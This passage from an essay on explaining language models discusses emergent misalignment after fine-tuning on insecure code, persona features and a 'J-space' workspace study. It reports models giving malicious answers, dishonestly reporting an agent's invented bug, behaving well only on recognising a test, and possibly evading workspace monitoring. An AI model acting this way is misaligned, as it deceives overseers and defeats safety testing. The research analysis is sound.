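This explains why the model decodes one message but fails on another that is no harder for a program. The explanation doesn't mention units or circuits, and adding them might not improve it. However, it gives Cummins little support, because it doesn't break the capacity to decode into simpler capacities. It is closer to a causal history, which mechanists already accept without a description of parts.

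Appealing to the training task also leaves the capacity itself unexplained. McCoy and colleagues write that once we recognise that these models are next-word predictors, it becomes remarkable that they can do rot-13 at all. We can use the training task to predict where a model will make errors, but not to identify the steps it takes when it succeeds.

### Can behaviour show that a model understands?

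Some questions about language models are about those steps. In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) argues that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether a model is intelligent or understands what it writes. He calls the method of a 2023 study "wrongheaded". In that study, Microsoft researchers gave GPT-4 new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine, law and other fields, and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence.

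His first objection is that our reason for trusting such tests doesn't apply to language models. When a child passes a test of whether she can tell what someone else believes, we infer that she reasoned much as an adult would, because we already know that children's brains resemble adults' and have the same evolutionary origin. This is also true of crows, to a lesser extent. We have no such background knowledge about a language model, which was trained on a vast amount of text from the internet and may reach its answers in an entirely different way.

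The second objection is that something unintelligent could pass the test. Grzankowski borrows an example from Block, who imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would converse as well as a person by looking up each reply. No real machine could store so many replies, but the example shows that good answers don't guarantee intelligence. Flexibility doesn't guarantee it either. In another thought experiment, an octopus taps an undersea telegraph cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages of two castaways, and begins to answer them. It has no stored replies to look up, but it doesn't seem to know what "coconut" means.

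Grzankowski thinks the octopus lacks sensitivity to meaning, which he explains using the philosopher Fred Dretske's work. Suppose a state inside an animal reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead. If the animal learns to reach up whenever it is in that state, and learns this *because* the state indicates fruit, then the state represents fruit and its meaning helps to explain the reaching. Training could do the same for a state inside a neural network. Grzankowski therefore recommends using mechanistic interpretability to find out whether networks use symbols because of what the symbols mean.

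His argument gives good reason to reject autonomy in evidence, but it leaves functional explanation mostly intact. He wants to know what processes a thinking machine goes through, which an algorithm could describe, and he doesn't require the machine to be made of any particular material. On Dretske's account, looking inside may not be enough either. Whether a state represents fruit depends partly on why the animal came to use it, and we could know every weight in a finished network without knowing why training produced those weights.

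### Did the model adopt a persona?

In a case from 2025, researchers first found a strange pattern in a model's behaviour and then looked for its cause inside the model. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, the model answered a request for code with code that had security flaws, without telling the user. They then asked the fine-tuned model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, or gave malicious advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

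One explanation is that the model adopted a persona. A person who secretly gives customers dangerous code is probably malicious in other ways, and a model that has learned to write like such a person may answer other questions as that person would.

Betley and colleagues' control experiments support this without looking inside the model. They kept the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. So the flaws in the code were not enough to cause the change, which depended on what the code implied about its author. The misaligned models also behaved differently from models trained to accept harmful requests, so the training had not just removed their safeguards.

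Later that year, Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare patterns in the model's activations before and after fine-tuning. Several patterns that had become stronger seemed to correspond to misaligned personas. The most important, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model give misaligned answers, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. They could also use the feature to predict whether a model would be misaligned. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the misalignment.

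"It adopted a persona" seems to have been a sketch that Wang and colleagues filled in. They found a pattern in the activations that does what the persona was supposed to do, and they showed by intervention that it affects the answers. Betley and colleagues' experiments could not show this. Because one pattern has such broad effects, competing hypotheses, such as the idea that the training had taught the model many separate bad habits, are now less likely.

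But Wang and colleagues' finding is still largely a functional description. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside the network and for what that pattern represents, which philosophers distinguish as the vehicle and its content. An engineer could find the vehicle and measure its effects without knowing whether it stands for a malicious character, a sarcastic tone or a kind of text. Wang and colleagues called the pattern they found a persona because of the texts that activate it and the answers it produces.

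Whether the original explanation was complete depends on which contrast it is meant to explain. If we ask why a model became misaligned after training on insecure code but not after training on the same code for a class, the behavioural explanation, that only the first set of examples suggested a malicious author, seems to answer the question. If we ask why the misaligned model gave a malicious answer this time when it usually gives a harmless one, "it adopted a persona" hardly helps, because the model presumably had the same training both times. A difference in the strength of the toxic pattern might explain it, but then we would want to know why the strength varied.

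### Using a theory of the mind to search a network

Wang and colleagues compared two versions of a model and then worked out what the differences meant. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a theory from psychology to decide what to look for. They work at Anthropic and mainly studied its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processors that work without our awareness, such as those that keep us upright. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, from which many processors can read it. We can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. The theory is about access to information, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have experiences.

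They looked for representations that the model could put into words, and then checked whether these also had the other properties of a workspace. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations at one layer affects what the model is likely to say, either next or later. It averages these effects over a thousand texts:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

Here *h*_ℓ,*t* is the activation at layer ℓ and position *t* in a text, and *h*_final,*t*′ is the last-layer activation at the same position or a later one. The model already converts its last-layer activation into a score for each word in its vocabulary. Combining this conversion with *J*_ℓ gives a direction at layer ℓ for each word.

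Averaging across texts is meant to exclude effects peculiar to particular contexts. Suppose a small push in one direction changes the score of "dog" by +0.3, +0.1 and −0.1 in three texts. The average effect is +0.1, so the direction generally makes the model more likely to mention dogs. A direction that raised the score in one text and lowered it equally in another would have an average effect of zero.

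Usually no more than about 25 of these directions are strongly active at once. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of such combinations the J-space. It accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations.

They then tested whether the model uses these representations in its reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider without writing the word. The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers. When they swapped it for the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, a swap produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

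Swapping the animals worked only at an earlier point in the network than swapping the answers did, as we would expect if the model represents the animal first. This is evidence against the possibility that the direction for "spider" contained some of the answer "8", so that the swap changed the answer directly.

They also had to show that changing other parts of the activations would not work as well. For 90 questions, they built representations of the missing step without using the lens, and divided each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part, which made up only about 10–15% of the representation, changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they prevented that part from affecting the J-space further on.

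A workspace should also make the same information available for many purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital, the language and the continent the model gave. But across sixteen kinds of question, the ordinary swap worked in only 76 of 192 cases, and a swap of twice the strength worked in 101. The swap failed mostly where the original word was weakly active, which was especially common with numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or it may represent them in the workspace in a way the lens doesn't detect.

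### Separating automatic and flexible processes

The experiments that would be hardest to replace with behavioural ones concern automatic tasks. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations as it read a question about the passage. The model answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish.

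The swap suggests that the model uses different representations to name the language and to write in it. We might not have guessed this from its behaviour without the swap, when it does both correctly. They changed the activations only where the model read the question, so it could still have recognised the language from the passage itself, but a broader experiment points the same way. When they removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position across a range of layers, the model could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it did much worse at translating, writing sonnets and answering questions with an unstated step. Its answers to mathematical problems suffered less when it could write out its working, perhaps because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

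In another test, the model had to break lines of text at the right width, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the J-space while it did this. But when the model had to say how long a line was, numbers appeared there, and changing them changed its answer from 46 to 65.

Here a functional distinction from psychology, between automatic and flexible processes, predicted the effects of changing a network's activations. But the prediction is less precise than it seems. Gurnee and colleagues say that we could define a task as automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space, but then it would be trivially true that automatic tasks don't need it. They also can't yet tell in advance whether the model will use the J-space for any given task. The theory predicted clear cases, such as continuing a passage, but it doesn't yet explain what makes a case clear.

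The theory also suggested a new way to train a model. If a model reasons with representations of what it might say, then changing what it would say should change how it reasons, even when it says nothing. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to give ethical reflections if someone interrupted it and asked for them. They then tested it without interruption in situations where an agent had invented a software bug and the model had to report on the agent's progress. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 meant presenting the invented bug as real. Removing directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score back to 0.22, but made no difference in the original model.

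### Is it really a workspace?

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory for the brain, find many parallels between the brain and the model, but also differences. In the brain, information enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden change in which a weak signal either spreads widely or dies away. In their first draft, they objected that nobody had shown ignition in the model.

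Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment in which they fed the model blends of two country names, in varying proportions, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit …". In the early layers, the activations changed gradually with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they stayed close to those for one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as a sign of all-or-none behaviour but still think that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

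They also note that 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory. Many of these concepts may be aspects of the same idea, and later analyses suggested only about six separate ideas across all the layers. The brain's workspace is supposed to use specialised neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. Dehaene and Naccache call such details "largely irrelevant" to whether machines can achieve conscious processing.

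That is a version of Fodor's argument from multiple realization, and it works for the type of neuron but less well for how signals travel. The brain keeps information in the workspace by sending signals round in loops, while a language model passes them through its layers once for each word. If the loops only give the brain enough steps, the layers could do the same job, as Gurnee and colleagues suggest. But if the workspace has to keep itself active without new input, the loops are part of the function, and a single pass can't replace them. We need an exact theory of what a workspace must do before we can sort the details into function and implementation.

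In a further commentary, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long question whether the J-space is a single thing. They separate three claims. The weakest is that some of the model's representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that these representations form one unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what effects the contents have. The strongest is that the stream also connects specialised modules, as the workspace does in the brain according to global workspace theory. They find the evidence strong for the first claim, suggestive for the second and weaker for the third.

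They worry that the lens selects directions with large effects on the output, so it may not be surprising that these directions also have wide effects inside the model. They also worry that it finds directions for words rather than concepts. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may each have their own direction although one concept would cover all three, while "sheepdog" may have no direction of its own. Counting active directions is therefore a poor way to measure how many ideas the workspace can hold.

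In global workspace theory, information competes for entry to the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes a representation to enter the J-space, so "competes" is a placeholder for an unknown cause. They also don't claim to have found modules. To that extent the theory is a mechanism sketch, and the J-space fills in only part of it. But if language models turn out to have no modules, more detail won't complete the sketch, and researchers will have to change the functional theory to describe what a workspace does in a system without modules.

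### What should researchers look for?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that researchers should stop trying to explain language models from the bottom up. They think an explanation of such a complex system in terms of its small parts is unlikely to be simple enough for people to understand. They would start instead with patterns across many units and how those patterns relate to behaviour.

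Williams and colleagues deny that mechanistic research is reductionist, since they don't regard any one level as the real one, and they call the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic research misleading. This answers Hendrycks and Hiscott if they object to mechanistic explanation as such, but it doesn't address their doubt that the detailed work will ever prove useful, which depends on the results.

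In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommended a change of priorities. They have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks as completely as possible, and now choose a problem that matters for safety, find a task on which they can measure progress, and try the simplest methods first. If they can solve the problem by asking the model questions or reading its written reasoning, they don't need to examine its activations.

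Others want to keep several kinds of explanation. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) proposes explaining networks at multiple levels, as researchers do with the brain. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues hope for a "learning mechanics" that uses mathematical laws to predict how training affects a network's performance and representations. They compare learning mechanics to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other. Learning mechanics would mostly describe averages and leave out what individual units do. Simon and colleagues consider this a strength, since a theory as detailed as the network itself would be useless.

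These recommendations conflict less than they seem to, because they serve different aims. A team that wants to reduce misaligned answers can use the toxic persona feature without knowing how it works, much as sailors used tide tables before Newton explained the tides. DeepMind's team is right that we don't need to understand everything about a model to solve such a problem. But an explanation that yields good predictions may still be incomplete, and it may then fail when conditions change.

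In a safety test, for example, a model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the J-space during tests of how a model would behave when it had a reason to do harm. When they removed these representations, the model showed some of the harmful behaviour that had been absent. Someone who had only watched the model in the tests might have attributed its good behaviour to good values and predicted that it would behave the same way everywhere.

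The J-space can mislead people too. Gurnee and colleagues think monitoring it would help detect harmful plans, but they don't claim it would be enough. If training had made a harmful behaviour automatic, a model might no longer use the J-space for it, just as it doesn't use the J-space to break a line of text at the right width.
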